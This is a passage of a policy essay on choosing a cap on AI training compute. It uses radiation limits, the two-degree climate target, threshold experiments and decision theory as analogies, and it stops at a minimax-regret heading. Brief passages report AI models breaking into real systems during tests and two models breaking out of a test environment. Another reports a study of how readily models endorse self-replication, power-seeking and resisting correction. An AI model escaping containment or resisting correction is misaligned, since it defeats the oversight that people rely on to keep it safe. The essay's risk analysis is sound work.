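Toxicologists have checked their factors against data on hundreds of chemicals, but there is no record of past compute caps to show whether a factor of 100 is usually enough. Toxicologists can also tolerate more mistakes. If 100 is too small for 15 to 20% of chemicals, some sensitive people may suffer mild effects, and regulators can lower the limit once they find out. Someone who expects a dangerous model to cause a catastrophe could not accept a method that failed that often.

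## Radiation protection: limits where no dose is taken to be safe

The safety factors for chemicals are based on the idea that a low enough dose does no harm. For cancer, radiation regulators use a standard model in which every dose adds some risk, so they have to set limits without a safe level to stay below. Whoever sets a compute cap may have to do the same. The calculations so far assumed that danger begins at one unknown point, but the risk from AI might rise steadily as models get larger.

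### The linear no-threshold model

Under the linear no-threshold model, the extra risk of cancer is proportional to the dose, however small the dose is. Scientists use grays to measure the energy that radiation leaves in the body, and adjust that figure for the type of radiation and the organs it reaches to get a dose in sieverts. For X-rays and gamma rays, the two figures are about equal. People receive an average of about 2.4 millisieverts (thousandths of a sievert) a year from natural sources.

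Most of the evidence comes from survivors of the atomic bombs. Among them, the risk of solid cancers (all except cancers of the blood) rises in proportion to dose down to about 100 milligrays. Below that, ordinary variation in cancer rates hides any effect, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework* (2026) explains. About 20% of Americans die of solid cancers anyway. If radiation adds 5 percentage points per sievert, a study needs about 100,000 people in each of two groups to have a good chance of detecting the effect of 100 millisieverts, and about 10 million in each for 10 millisieverts.

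The INWORKS study of nuclear workers covers doses closer to those that matter for limits. *Cancer mortality after low dose exposure to ionising radiation in workers* (Richardson, Leuraud and colleagues, 2023) reports on 309,932 workers in France, the United Kingdom and the United States, of whom 28,089 died of solid cancers. The death rate from these cancers rose by 52% per gray. Workers with any recorded dose had accumulated only about 21 milligrays on average, which works out to about 1% more deaths from solid cancers.

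| Workers' total dose | Increase in solid cancer deaths per gray | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 52% | 27% to 77% |
| Up to 100 milligrays | 112% | 45% to 180% |
| Up to 50 milligrays | 138% | 20% to 260% |
| Up to 20 milligrays | 130% | −133% to 406% |

If anything, the effect per gray looks larger at low doses, which is the opposite of what a threshold would produce. But below 20 milligrays, the data are consistent with a large harm, no harm or even a benefit. Richardson and colleagues had no record of who smoked, but the increase fell only to 46% when they left out lung cancer, so smoking probably does not explain it. Among men who were 20 to 60 when the bombs fell, the increase was 32% per sievert, which is within the margin of error.

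The way radiation damages DNA is a reason to expect a straight-line relationship between dose and cancer risk. The damage occurs along the tracks of single particles. At low doses the tracks are too sparse to interact, so halving the dose halves the number of damaged cells but not the damage to each one. The epidemiologist Richard Wakeford makes this argument in the foreword to *Low dose extrapolation of radiation related cancer risk* (2005), a report by the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent body whose advice underlies most countries' rules. Wakeford adds that studies of medical X-rays have found more cancer at doses of around 10 milligrays.

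### Limits without a safe dose

The ICRP recommends that radiation workers receive no more than 20 millisieverts a year on average over five years, and no more than 50 in any one year. Its limit for the public is 1 millisievert a year, on top of natural and medical exposure. The United States has the same public limit but allows workers 50 millisieverts every year.

Doses at these limits still carry some risk. *Biological and Epidemiological Information on Health Risks Attributable to Ionising Radiation* (Cox, Hendry and colleagues, 2005), a draft for the ICRP, estimates the lifetime harm from cancer, weighted for severity, at 4.6% per sievert for adult workers and 5.9% for the whole population. At those rates, a worker who receives 20 millisieverts in a year takes on about a 1 in 1,100 chance of a serious cancer, and someone exposed at the public limit takes on about a 1 in 17,000 chance.

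Setting a limit of this kind means deciding how much risk to accept. When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) last rewrote its rules, in 1991, it chose a worker limit at which the chance of dying from radiation-induced cancer roughly matched the chance of dying on the job in other industries.

Regulators treat direct tissue damage, such as skin burns, more like the effects of a food additive. Burns appear only above a certain dose, so regulators set the limit some way below it. They have long treated cataracts the same way, but newer evidence suggests that cataracts begin at lower doses than once thought, or have no threshold at all.

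Because doses below the cancer limits still carry risk, regulators also require operators to keep them "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). Whether a reduction is reasonable depends on its cost and the harm it prevents. If every millisievert does the same harm, an operator should pay to avoid one whenever doing so costs less than the monetary value of that harm. The expected-loss rule for a compute cap uses the same reasoning.

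### The critics and the American order

According to Japan's Ministry of the Environment, the French academies of medicine and science argued in 2005 that doses below some level cause no cancer. They noted that people in parts of India and China with high natural radiation have no more cancer than people elsewhere, and that researchers keep finding new ways the body defends itself against small doses.

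Some critics even think that small doses are good for people. The evidence for this is weak. As *Overview of Biological, Epidemiological, and Clinical Evidence of Radiation Hormesis* acknowledges, places with more natural radiation tend to have less cancer, but many of them are at high altitude, where the air is cleaner. Residents of Misasa, a Japanese spa town with a lot of radon, a radioactive gas, had low cancer death rates. A later study compared residents with more and less radon in their homes and found no difference.

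If there is a threshold, it is probably low. The NRC cites a 2020 analysis that concluded any threshold would be at most 10 millisieverts, a fifth of the annual limit for American workers.

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider both the linear model and ALARA, and to consider adopting "determinate" limits. The order said the model lacked a "sound scientific basis", the American Institute of Physics reported. In response, the NRC proposed in July 2026 to keep the model but drop ALARA. The NRC found no alternative model ready for use. It also declined to rely on simple go/no-go limits, because those require a threshold and nobody has established one for cancer.

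The basic dose limits would stay the same, although workers could exceed some yearly limits if their total over several years stayed within bounds. A series of fixed dose levels would replace ALARA, triggering stricter precautions as doses approached the limit. The NRC complains that operators kept reducing tiny doses "without a reasonable stopping point", often spending much more than the NRC considers the reduction worth.

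The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* (2026) objects that the NRC confirmed the science behind the old rule while weakening the protection. The criticism seems fair. If the linear model is right, the natural remedy for overspending is to enforce a price per unit of dose. Fixed levels are easier to enforce, but an operator already below the lowest one would have little reason to make even a cheap reduction. The Energy Department has already dropped ALARA for the reactors it regulates. AIP reported that the NRC's final rules were due in November 2026.

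### Whether AI abilities arrive suddenly

The danger from AI could have a real threshold, as radiation burns do, or it could have none, like the cancer risk from radiation. Which it resembles depends partly on whether abilities appear suddenly as training compute grows. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al.) lists abilities that smaller models lacked and larger ones had. Versions of GPT-3, for example, could hardly add or subtract three-digit numbers until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP.

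In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues traced many of these jumps to the way researchers scored the tests. Suppose an answer has ten parts and only a perfect answer counts. A model that gets each part right 70% of the time scores about 3%, and one that does so 95% of the time scores 60%. The score seems to jump even if skill at each part rises steadily.

Later work suggests that jumps in ability are partly due to how ability is measured, but that abilities remain hard to predict. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, studied five families of models on twelve multiple-choice tests. On the ARC Challenge reasoning test, the probability a model gave to the right answer followed compute closely for about 90% of the questions. That fell to 40% when the probability was measured relative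 to those of the listed wrong answers, and right-or-wrong scores followed compute even less closely. Forecasting a score therefore also requires forecasting how much probability a model will give to each wrong answer. They also cite Du and colleagues (2024), who found that abilities become predictable only once pretraining loss has fallen below a certain level. Small runs may therefore give little warning of what a large one can do.

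In *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) trained 255 small models with between 10^18 and 10^20 FLOP each. They tested the models on MMLU, among other tests. MMLU is a broad exam that researchers had cited as an example of a sudden ability. Changing the question format raised the share of variation in the models' MMLU losses explained by compute from 28% to 61%, but barely changed accuracy.

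Held and colleagues also measured how readily the models agreed with statements describing risky behavior. As compute increased, agreement rose for statements about self-improvement, self-replication and gaining influence, but stayed flat or fell for those about scheming and resisting correction. These results are weak evidence about models near a danger point, because the averages all stayed within a few points of 50% and the largest of these models used a ten-thousandth of the compute that the lowest proposed cap would allow.

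### How smooth gains can have abrupt results

Harm may not increase smoothly even if every skill improves smoothly. The objection to all-or-nothing scoring does not apply when the real outcome is all or nothing, as when one wrong step ruins an attempt to make a weapon. Suppose, for illustration, that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP makes an error that ruins the attempt in 4% of steps, and that each tenfold increase in training compute halves that rate.

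| Training compute (FLOP) | Errors per step | Success on a 10-step task | Success on a 100-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 4% | 66% | 2% |
| 10^25 | 2% | 82% | 13% |
| 10^26 | 1% | 90% | 37% |
| 10^27 | 0.5% | 95% | 61% |

Someone who tested only the short task would see modest progress, while success on the long task went from nearly impossible to more likely than not. That change takes three orders of magnitude of compute, the full range between the lowest and highest proposed caps. At the recent 10.7-fold yearly growth in effective compute, it would take about three years. The change is gradual on a scale of compute, though it might seem abrupt to a legislature.

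Automated research could produce a sharper threshold. Suppose each doubling of training efficiency lets AI find r further doublings. If r is 0.5, the first doubling leads to half of another, then a quarter, and so on, so the total approaches two. If r is 0.9, the total approaches ten. Once r reaches 1, the total has no limit, just as a nuclear chain reaction sustains itself once each fission sets off, on average, one more.

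Better models might raise r gradually for years with no dramatic effect until it passed 1. Tom Davidson's takeoff model includes this kind of feedback. A shortage of chips for experiments would slow the process, and nobody has measured r well. Still, the feedback is a reason to expect a real danger point even if no single ability appears suddenly.

### Why one choice of cap comes out the same

An authority that has to choose a cap once, by comparing expected losses and benefits, doesn't need to settle this question. In one possible world, there is a sharp danger point somewhere on the illustrative curve, and everything below it is harmless. In another, there is no danger point, and each increase in compute carries a known chance of catastrophe. The table gives one set of these chances.

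| Increase in the largest run | Chance of catastrophe from this increase, if none has happened yet | Total chance so far |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^24 FLOP | 2% | 2% |
| 10^24 to 10^25 | 7% | 9% |
| 10^25 to 10^26 | 18% | 25% |
| 10^26 to 10^27 | 33% | 50% |

The last column equals the chance, in the first world, that the danger point lies below each level. The authority there doesn't know where the danger point is, so it faces the same odds as it would in the second world. A sharp danger point at an unknown place therefore gives a smooth curve of expected risk, and the best cap is the same in both worlds.

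The best cap barely changes if the damage, rather than the chance of catastrophe, grows steadily with the cap. In the notation of the earlier rule, suppose a cap of 10^c FLOP is certain to lead to damage of V × F(c). The authority should then raise the cap as long as b, the benefit of a tenfold higher cap, is greater than V × f(c). The earlier rule multiplied b by 1 − F(c), the chance that no catastrophe had happened yet, which is close to 1 for a low cap. Leaving this factor out raises the best cap by about 1% if V/b is 100 and by about 30% if V/b is 8, and nobody can set a compute cap precisely enough for either difference to matter.

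The ICRP estimated cancer risk from radiation with and without an uncertain threshold. It found that, unless a threshold is virtually certain, allowing for one lowers the estimated risk per unit of dose, but not to zero. If there is a 50% chance that a given dose lies below a threshold, the expected risk from it is half what the linear model predicts. That might justify a looser limit, but it would not justify ignoring the dose.

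### What the difference does change

Before a training run, a small breach of the cap is equally risky whether there is a sharp danger point or each run carries its own independent chance of catastrophe. On the illustrative curve, a developer who exceeds a cap of 10^25 FLOP by 30% adds about a 1.4% chance of catastrophe in either case. If there is a sharp danger point, fifty such runs by different developers are no riskier than one, because if the first stays below the danger point, so do the others. If the risks are independent, fifty runs add up to about a 50% chance, so the authority has to limit the number of large runs as well as their size.

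The two sides on radiation disagree about whether the risks from tiny doses add up across many people. Under the linear model, a tiny dose to each of a million people causes as many cancers as a dose ten times larger to each of 100,000. If there is a threshold, the tiny dose may cause none. AI risk probably follows both patterns to some degree. Two runs of the same size with the same methods should produce similar abilities, but luck may play a larger part in whether a capable model is misaligned or gets stolen.

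Warnings are likely only if the damage grows with compute. If the worst accident became ten times as costly with each tenfold increase, accidents costing $10 billion and $100 billion would come before one costing $1 trillion. An authority could then begin with a high cap and lower it as losses mounted. There would be no such warnings if the danger point were sharp. The incidents of 2026, in which models broke into real systems during tests, suggest that some harms build up gradually. They are weaker evidence about automated research or weapons, where a near miss may do no visible damage. Warnings can also come late. Richardson and colleagues allowed ten years between a dose and any death it might cause.

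The same distinction determines whether anyone can ever call a level safe. If there is a sharp danger point, one harmless and thoroughly tested run shows that every other run of that size using the same methods is safe too. If each run instead carries its own independent chance of catastrophe, n harmless runs show only that the chance per run is probably below about 3/n. A hundred harmless runs would still be consistent with a 3% chance per run, and showing that the chance is probably below one in a million would take about three million harmless runs.

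An authority that could not call any level of training compute safe would have to decide how much risk to accept, as radiation regulators do. Their figure of one in 1,100 corresponds to a cap of about 10^22.3 FLOP on the illustrative curve, but the authority could not simply adopt it. Society can tolerate that chance for each radiation worker partly because the workers' cancers occur separately, whereas an AI catastrophe could strike everyone at once.

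There would also be a case for an AI version of ALARA, since using less compute than the cap allows lowers the risk further, unless the run is already below a level known to be safe. The NRC's experience suggests that such a rule should put a dollar value on reducing risk from the start. In the earlier invented figures, a catastrophe costs $1 trillion and each order of magnitude of compute brings $100 billion in benefits. Halving the largest run from 10^25 FLOP to 5 × 10^24 cuts the chance of catastrophe from about 9.1% to 6.3%. That reduction is worth about $29 billion, and the benefits given up are worth about $30 billion. A developer with an average use for the extra compute could therefore just about justify the larger run, but one with a less valuable use would have to keep to the smaller one.

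## The two-degree climate target: irreversible steps and the value of waiting

A radiation regulator who finds a limit too high can lower it, and workers will receive smaller doses from then on. Mistakes in climate policy are harder to correct because most of the warming from past emissions lasts for centuries after emissions stop. Governments still had to choose a limit without knowing where serious danger begins, and they chose 2°C above pre-industrial temperatures. Releasing a dangerous AI model would be at least as hard to undo. The earlier calculations treated the cap as a single decision, but an authority that can decide again later should also consider what it might learn by waiting.

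### How 2°C became the limit

*Three views of two degrees* (Jaeger and Jaeger, 2010) traces the two-degree target to a remark by the economist William Nordhaus. In papers from 1975 and 1977, he suggested keeping the climate within its normal long-term range, and noted that a further 2 or 3°C would take it beyond anything in the last several hundred thousand years. Nordhaus gave no data for the remark, called the process of setting such standards "deeply unsatisfactory", and by 2010 had forgotten making the suggestion.

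In 1990 an international advisory group gave a different reason for the 2°C target. It expected the risk of grave damage to ecosystems to increase rapidly above that level. But its report warned that rapid and unpredictable responses might begin above 1°C, according to Carbon Brief's *Two degrees* (2014).

A German government advisory council derived the two-degree target in 1995. It took the highest global average temperature of the past 800,000 years or so, about 16.1°C, and allowed half a degree more, for a ceiling of 16.6°C. The world was then at 15.3°C, which left 1.3°C, and it had already warmed by about 0.7°C, so the total allowed warming came to 2°C. The council thus set its limit above the highest temperature on record, whereas toxicologists set theirs at a hundredth of the highest harmless dose.

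European environment ministers adopted the 2°C limit in 1996. The Copenhagen Accord of 2009 described it as "the scientific view", and governments formally committed to it in Cancún a year later. In Paris in 2015 they agreed to keep warming well below 2°C and to try for 1.5°C.

Many scientists rejected the Copenhagen Accord's description of the 2°C target. Knutti, Rogelj and colleagues point out in *A scientific critique of the two-degree climate change target* that no scientific assessment had ever defended or recommended a particular target. They call 2°C a compromise between what seemed possible and what seemed desirable. Scientists know more about what would happen beyond a climate threshold than about where the threshold lies. The University of Exeter's *Policy implications* notes that nobody has clearly linked any large-scale tipping point to 2°C, and that estimates of the dangerous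 level start at about 1°C. Experts' estimates of the chance that a major Atlantic current would break down this century ranged from 0 to 80%.

Cost-benefit analysis did not settle the number either, because the result depended on the cost and benefit curves used. Nordhaus later calculated that the best path would let warming reach about 3.5°C around 2200. Jaeger and Jaeger drew different curves, consistent with the British government's Stern Review, and found that 2°C looked quite reasonable. The best compute cap depends on V/b in much the same way.

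Jaeger and Jaeger defend 2°C as a focal point, a choice people make because they expect others to make it. Strangers who had to meet in Paris without agreeing on a place would probably go to the Eiffel Tower. Many European cities limit cars to 50 kilometers an hour, though nothing special happens at 50. The proposed compute caps are also round numbers. Since nobody can set a cap more precisely than to within about a factor of ten, negotiators lose little by choosing a power of ten.

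A temperature target doesn't set how much any one country may emit, so every country can endorse it and leave the cuts to others. A compute cap avoids this weakness because every developer can tell exactly which training runs it forbids. But a fixed number of FLOP allows more capable models every year, while 2°C means the same today as it did in 1996.

Setting the target has not kept the world on course to meet it. WMO's *State of the Climate Update for COP31* (2026) puts the average temperature for January to September 2026 at about 1.47°C above the 1850–1900 level. *1.5摄氏度升温阈值99%被突破，厄尔尼诺还将推高全球气温* (潘, 2026) reports that the European Union's Copernicus service gives a more than 99% chance that the whole year will exceed 1.5°C, which only 2024 has done before. A single year above 1.5°C does not breach the Paris limits, which concern long-term warming. But Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports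 that the UN Environment Programme now considers a temporary breach of 1.5°C "inevitable". The programme projects warming of 2.6°C this century if countries keep their pledges and 2.8°C on current policies, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026).

A breach of the two-degree target can be temporary because people could remove carbon dioxide from the air, although doing so would be very expensive. Nobody knows how to recall a model that thousands of people have copied.

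### Why an unknown threshold deters less

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested whether an uncertain threshold makes people more careful. They had 400 students play for real money in groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to ten poker chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip in the pot paid each member of the group €0.05. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, each member lost €15. Before contributing, the students proposed a group target and announced how much they would give, but neither was binding.

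When everyone knew that the threshold was 150 chips, eight of ten groups reached it. When only the size of the loss was uncertain, anywhere from €10 to €20, all ten groups did. But when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, and a spinning wheel decided it afterward, the average total fell from 151 to 77 chips. All 20 groups that faced an uncertain threshold, with or without an uncertain loss, suffered the catastrophe. Students facing only an uncertain threshold proposed higher targets than those who knew it, yet 82% gave less than they had pledged.

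The incentives explain most of this. If the threshold is 150 chips and the others have given 135, your 15 chips prevent you from losing €15. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more expensive chip costs you €1, pays you back €0.05 and lowers your chance of losing €15 by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15. You therefore lose €0.80 by contributing it, although the group gains €1 overall. Until the group has given 100 chips, an extra chip doesn't reduce the risk.

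A narrower range makes each chip more valuable. Contributing pays for the individual once the range is narrower than

15 ÷ (1 − 0.05) ≈ 15.8 chips

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested this prediction in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, with ten groups for each of five ranges.

| Threshold (chips) | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Students who gave at least what they pledged |
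|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | None | 18% |

Cooperation collapsed about where the theory predicted. The first and last rows match the 2012 results and apparently come from the same groups, so the new evidence is in the three middle rows.

Later research might narrow the range while negotiations are under way. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, studied this with 240 people in groups of six, who contributed money over ten rounds. Most groups began knowing only that the threshold lay between $0 and $240, and some received a warning halfway through that narrowed this range. Of the groups that knew the threshold from the start, 90% gave at least $120, the middle of the range, compared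 with 30% of those that never learned more. The share was 40% among groups whose warning narrowed the range to $84–156, and 70% among those whose warning narrowed it to $108–132. With ten groups of each kind, even the difference between 30% and 70% could be chance. Only 20% of the groups with the narrower warning gave the $132 needed to be certain of safety.

Students playing for €15 may not behave like governments. AI also differs from climate in that emissions from all countries add together, while a single large training run is enough to cross a sharp danger point, if there is one. Fear of catastrophe can still deter a country from breaking a compute cap. Suppose the danger point is equally likely to be anywhere from 10^24 to 10^30 FLOP on a logarithmic scale, and the cap is 10^24. A country that secretly trains a model with ten times the compute the cap allows takes a one-in-six chance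 of catastrophe. It is better off obeying the cap if it would lose more than six times as much in a catastrophe as it would gain from the model.

That deterrent won't work on a government that doubts the catastrophe would happen or puts an enormous value on getting ahead of its rivals. It also weakens as the safety margin grows, because a country can exceed a very low cap with little danger to itself, so a cap with a large margin depends more on inspectors. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend adding a penalty that does not depend on nature, such as the trade restrictions that helped make the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer work. Members of a compute treaty could refuse to sell advanced chips to countries outside it.

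### What it is worth to keep a choice open

In 1974, Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and a paper by the French economist Claude Henry showed that uncertainty can be a reason to postpone an irreversible step. If a company wants to develop a wild valley, the government can preserve it now and still allow development later, but it cannot restore the valley once the company has built there. If the government expects to learn more about what the valley is worth, preserving it has an extra value that a simple comparison of costs and benefits leaves out. This is called quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

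The same reasoning applies to a compute cap. Suppose an authority chooses between a high cap and a low one in each of two periods. A high cap brings benefits worth 1 per period if models of that size are safe. There is a 5% chance that they are dangerous, in which case the high cap leads to a loss of 20 and no benefits. A low cap brings neither benefits nor losses.

- High cap now: 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 20 = 0.90
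- Low cap for good: 0
- Low cap now, raised only if research shows that it is safe: 0.95 × 1 = 0.95

The chance to learn makes the low cap the better first step, although an authority that compared only the first two options would choose the high cap. Without research, the authority would gain nothing by waiting, because raising the cap blindly in the second period is worth 0.95 − 1, or −0.05.

Waiting gives up one period's benefits if the larger models are safe, and avoids the loss if they are not. So it is worthwhile when

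chance of danger × loss > chance of safety × one period's benefit

Here the comparison is 1 against 0.95. Adding more periods doesn't change it, as long as the research takes only one period. A high cap for all twenty periods is worth 18, while waiting through the first is worth 18.05. So someone who believes that AI will bring enormous benefits for centuries can still favor a short wait.

The advantage in this example is thin, and small changes can remove it.

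| Assumptions | High cap now | Low cap for good | Low cap now, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.90 | 0 | **0.95** |
| 4% chance of danger | **1.12** | 0 | 0.96 |
| Research gives an answer only 80% of the time | **0.90** | 0 | 0.76 |
| Research misses one danger in ten | **0.90** | 0 | 0.85 |
| Loss of 100 | −3.10 | 0 | **0.95** |
| Loss of 100, answer 80% of the time | −3.10 | 0 | **0.76** |

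If the loss is 20, the research has to be about 95% reliable to justify waiting. If it is 100, the high cap is a bad bet anyway, so even mediocre research makes a low cap more valuable. The case for waiting is strongest for someone who would reject the high cap if no research were coming.

### Irreversible costs on both sides

*Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (Kolstad 1996) explains that climate policy involves two irreversible choices, whereas Arrow and Fisher's valley involves only one. Emissions cause warming that people cannot reverse, but cutting them requires expensive equipment that has no other use, and that money is wasted if warming turns out to be mild. The prospect of learning more is a reason to postpone both the emissions and the investment. Which effect is stronger depends on the costs, so learning can favor higher emissions today. *Uncertainty, Learning,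 Stock Externalities and Capital Irreversibilities* (Kolstad 1996) cites a 1994 paper in which Alistair and David Ulph also argued that irreversibility may not require lower emissions now.

In the two-period example, the high cap would be better again if introducing the low cap had an unrecoverable cost of just 0.06. Moving every large cluster into declared facilities, as MIRI's draft treaty requires, would be a cost of this kind.

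Raising the cap is irreversible mainly because model weights (the trained parameters) and research methods can spread beyond the developer's control. Nobody can recall weights after the developer releases them or a thief copies them, or make researchers forget a published method. But a developer can switch off a model that runs only on its own computers, as OpenAI did when it retired GPT-4.5. If the authority could withdraw a dangerous model in time in half of cases, the expected loss in the example would fall from 20 to 10, and the high cap would be worth 1.40, well above the 0.95 from waiting. An authority that raises its cap could therefore keep some of its options by forbidding the release of weights for models trained with more compute than the old cap allowed, although this would not prevent theft.

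A low cap can also become permanent. Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China each have a veto over lasting changes, so either could block an increase even after research had shown it to be safe. In the example, the high cap is better if the chance of this happening is more than about 5%. The treaty could reduce that chance by having the cap expire on a fixed date unless both governments renewed it. But then either government could end a cap that was still needed by refusing to renew it.

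Delay can also lead to deaths that the forbidden models would have prevented. About 60 million people die each year. If the models would have prevented 1% of those deaths, which is a guess, each year of delay means 600,000 more deaths. If the danger is human extinction, and one counts only people alive today, a year's delay is still worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 1 in 13,000. If the danger is an attack that would kill a million people, the delay would have to lower the chance of the attack by more than 60 percentage points. People may therefore disagree about how long to wait because they expect different catastrophes.

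### The build-up of unused progress

Waiting may also make the eventual increase more dangerous, a problem Larsen and colleagues raise in their analysis of limits on pretraining loss. Under such a limit, researchers would keep finding better methods that their companies could not fully use. Someone might leak or steal those methods, which would help developers who ignored the limit. A company could also jump most of the way to where it would have been without the limit if the limit ended or the company broke it.

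Under a compute cap, mainly chips build up, along with methods that work only in very large runs, because developers can use most new methods right away in runs that stay below the cap. Training compute had been growing about 3.6-fold a year. If companies kept buying chips at that pace to serve customers, then after a three-year freeze they could train a model with 47 times as much compute as the cap had allowed. They might buy fewer chips if they couldn't use them for training.

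Removing a cap that falls as methods improve would allow a larger jump than removing a fixed cap, because better methods go unused as well as extra compute. At the recent growth rate of 10.7-fold a year in effective compute, the jump after three years would be about 1,200-fold.

If there is a sharp danger point, a sudden jump in training compute is no more likely to cross it than a gradual climb to the same level. But a gradual climb lets people test each larger model before anyone trains the next, and stop if they see signs of danger. Larsen and colleagues note that a build-up under a limit does net harm only if the faster progress afterward outweighs the time gained, and that governments might lift the limit gradually or never. Nearly every way of slowing AI carries some risk of faster progress once the limits end. For example, a company that had to cut the share of its compute used for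 research could switch the chips back to research. Larsen and colleagues would also limit research into better pretraining methods. For a compute cap, the most useful precaution may be a treaty that from the start lets the cap rise by at most a factor of ten at a time, with testing between increases.

### Whether anyone can learn without training larger models

The argument for waiting assumes that knowledge will improve in the meantime. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that in Arrow and Fisher's model information arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops the valley. That assumption fits climate science fairly well. About a decade after Nordhaus's remark, scientists estimated past temperatures from an Antarctic ice core, without having to warm the planet, and the results supported the claim that the world had rarely if ever been much more than 2°C warmer.

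AI has no equivalent of the ice cores that record past climates. The most direct way to learn whether a model of a given size is dangerous is to train one. If that were the only way, the authority would learn nothing under a low cap, and the third option in the example would be worth 0 instead of 0.95. The authority would have to choose between setting a high cap now and keeping a low cap permanently.

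Testers could also give an existing model tools and extra computation to roughly preview runs up to about ten times larger, though this may improve different abilities than a larger run would. Small training runs can reveal trends, but not every sudden jump. Researchers can also use the models they already have to work on monitoring, security and defenses against weapons. That work would reduce the harm if someone crossed the danger point, though it would not show where that point is.

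A fixed compute cap also lets the authority learn what stronger models can do without raising it, because improving methods produce stronger models from the same compute. But one of those models might be dangerous. If the authority lowered the cap each year to avoid that risk, it would lose this source of evidence.

The authority could also allow one larger run under strict supervision. Hanemann (1989) notes in *Information and the concept of option value* that some standard conclusions change when the choice is how much to develop rather than whether to develop. Setting a cap is a choice about how much. Miotti's exempt consortium and MIRI's exception for safety evaluations could both allow such a run.

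The test run is worth its risk only if containment is good. Suppose the run would show for certain whether models of that size are dangerous, and that if they are, containment would prevent a catastrophe nine times out of ten. If a catastrophe means a loss of 100, the run is worth 0.95 − 0.05 × 0.1 × 100, or 0.45, which is better than either setting a high cap now or keeping a low cap permanently. If the loss is 20, the run is worth 0.85, slightly less than the high cap. With a loss of 100, containment has to work at least 81% of the time for the run to be better than never raising the cap. That reliability would have been hard to promise in July 2026, when two of OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment.

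## One choice of ceiling worked by four decision rules

Nearly all the calculations so far weighted each outcome by its probability. Those probabilities were guesses, and different guesses could change the best cap a lot. Decision theorists have proposed other rules for people who don't trust their probabilities, and a small invented example shows how much the choice of cap depends on the rule.

Suppose an authority can set the ceiling at 10^24, 10^25, 10^26 or 10^27 FLOP. Danger begins at 10^24.5, 10^25.5 or 10^26.5 FLOP, or somewhere above 10^27. Each order of magnitude above 10^24 adds 1 to the payoff. If the ceiling is above the danger point, a catastrophe occurs and the total payoff is −20.

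| Ceiling (FLOP) | Danger at 10^24.5 | Danger at 10^25.5 | Danger at 10^26.5 | Danger above 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10^25 | −20 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10^26 | −20 | −20 | 2 | 2 |
| 10^27 | −20 | −20 | −20 | 3 |

The authority chooses only once, so the table leaves out the value of waiting to learn more.

### Expected value

Say the authority gives the four cases probabilities of 2%, 8%, 20% and 70%. A ceiling of 10^25 is then safe 98% of the time, and its expected value is

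0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 20 = 0.58

The other ceilings come to 0 for 10^24, −0.2 for 10^26 and −3.9 for 10^27, so the authority should choose 10^25. The earlier hazard rule does the same thing on a continuous scale.

The case for this rule rests on two theorems. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that anyone whose choices are consistent in certain ways acts as if they were maximizing an expected value, using probabilities they have been given. Leonard Savage extended the result in 1954 to people who supply their own probabilities. But neither theorem requires the probabilities to match anything in the world, as Manski (2023) points out in *Credible Social Planning Under Uncertainty*, so an authority could be consistent and still badly wrong.

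A fairly small error in the probability estimate could change the best choice here. A ceiling of 10^25 is better than 10^24 only if the chance of danger at 10^24.5 is below 1 in 21, or about 4.8%. On the illustrative bell curve used earlier, the chance that danger begins between 10^24 and 10^25, given that it does not begin lower, is 7%, so the best choice is 10^24. With the distribution built from Cotra's hypotheses, the best choice is 10^26.

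### Maximin

Someone who thinks these probabilities are worthless can use the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome is 0 for a ceiling of 10^24 and −20 for each of the others, so the maximin choice is 10^24.

The rule comes from the statistician Abraham Wald, whose work on minimizing the maximum risk culminated in the 1950 book *Statistical Decision Functions*, according to the University of St Andrews. Wald thought the rule reasonable when the probabilities are unknown or don't exist.

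The usual objection to maximin is that it is far too pessimistic. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, one option yields 7 or 6 and another yields 15 or 5, depending on the circumstances. Maximin selects the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. In the ceiling example, maximin would select 10^24 even if the chance of danger at 10^24.5 were one in a billion, or if a catastrophe meant a loss of only 0.01.

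Savage noticed a related problem with maximin, that evidence may make no difference. Suppose a research program cut the chance of danger at 10^24.5 from 2% to one in a million. An authority that followed maximin would still keep the ceiling at 10^24, because the bad case would remain possible. This is a serious defect in a rule for setting caps, since the authority would have little reason to pay for research that could narrow the estimate but not settle it.

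There are better arguments for giving the worst case extra, but not total, weight. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* separates two of them. One is that people who can't give sharp probabilities should decide as if the unfavorable ones were true. The other is that bad outcomes deserve more attention even when the probabilities are known. Under the second argument, an official could fully accept the 2% figure and still prefer 10^24 because they dislike gambling with everyone's future.

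### Minimax regret

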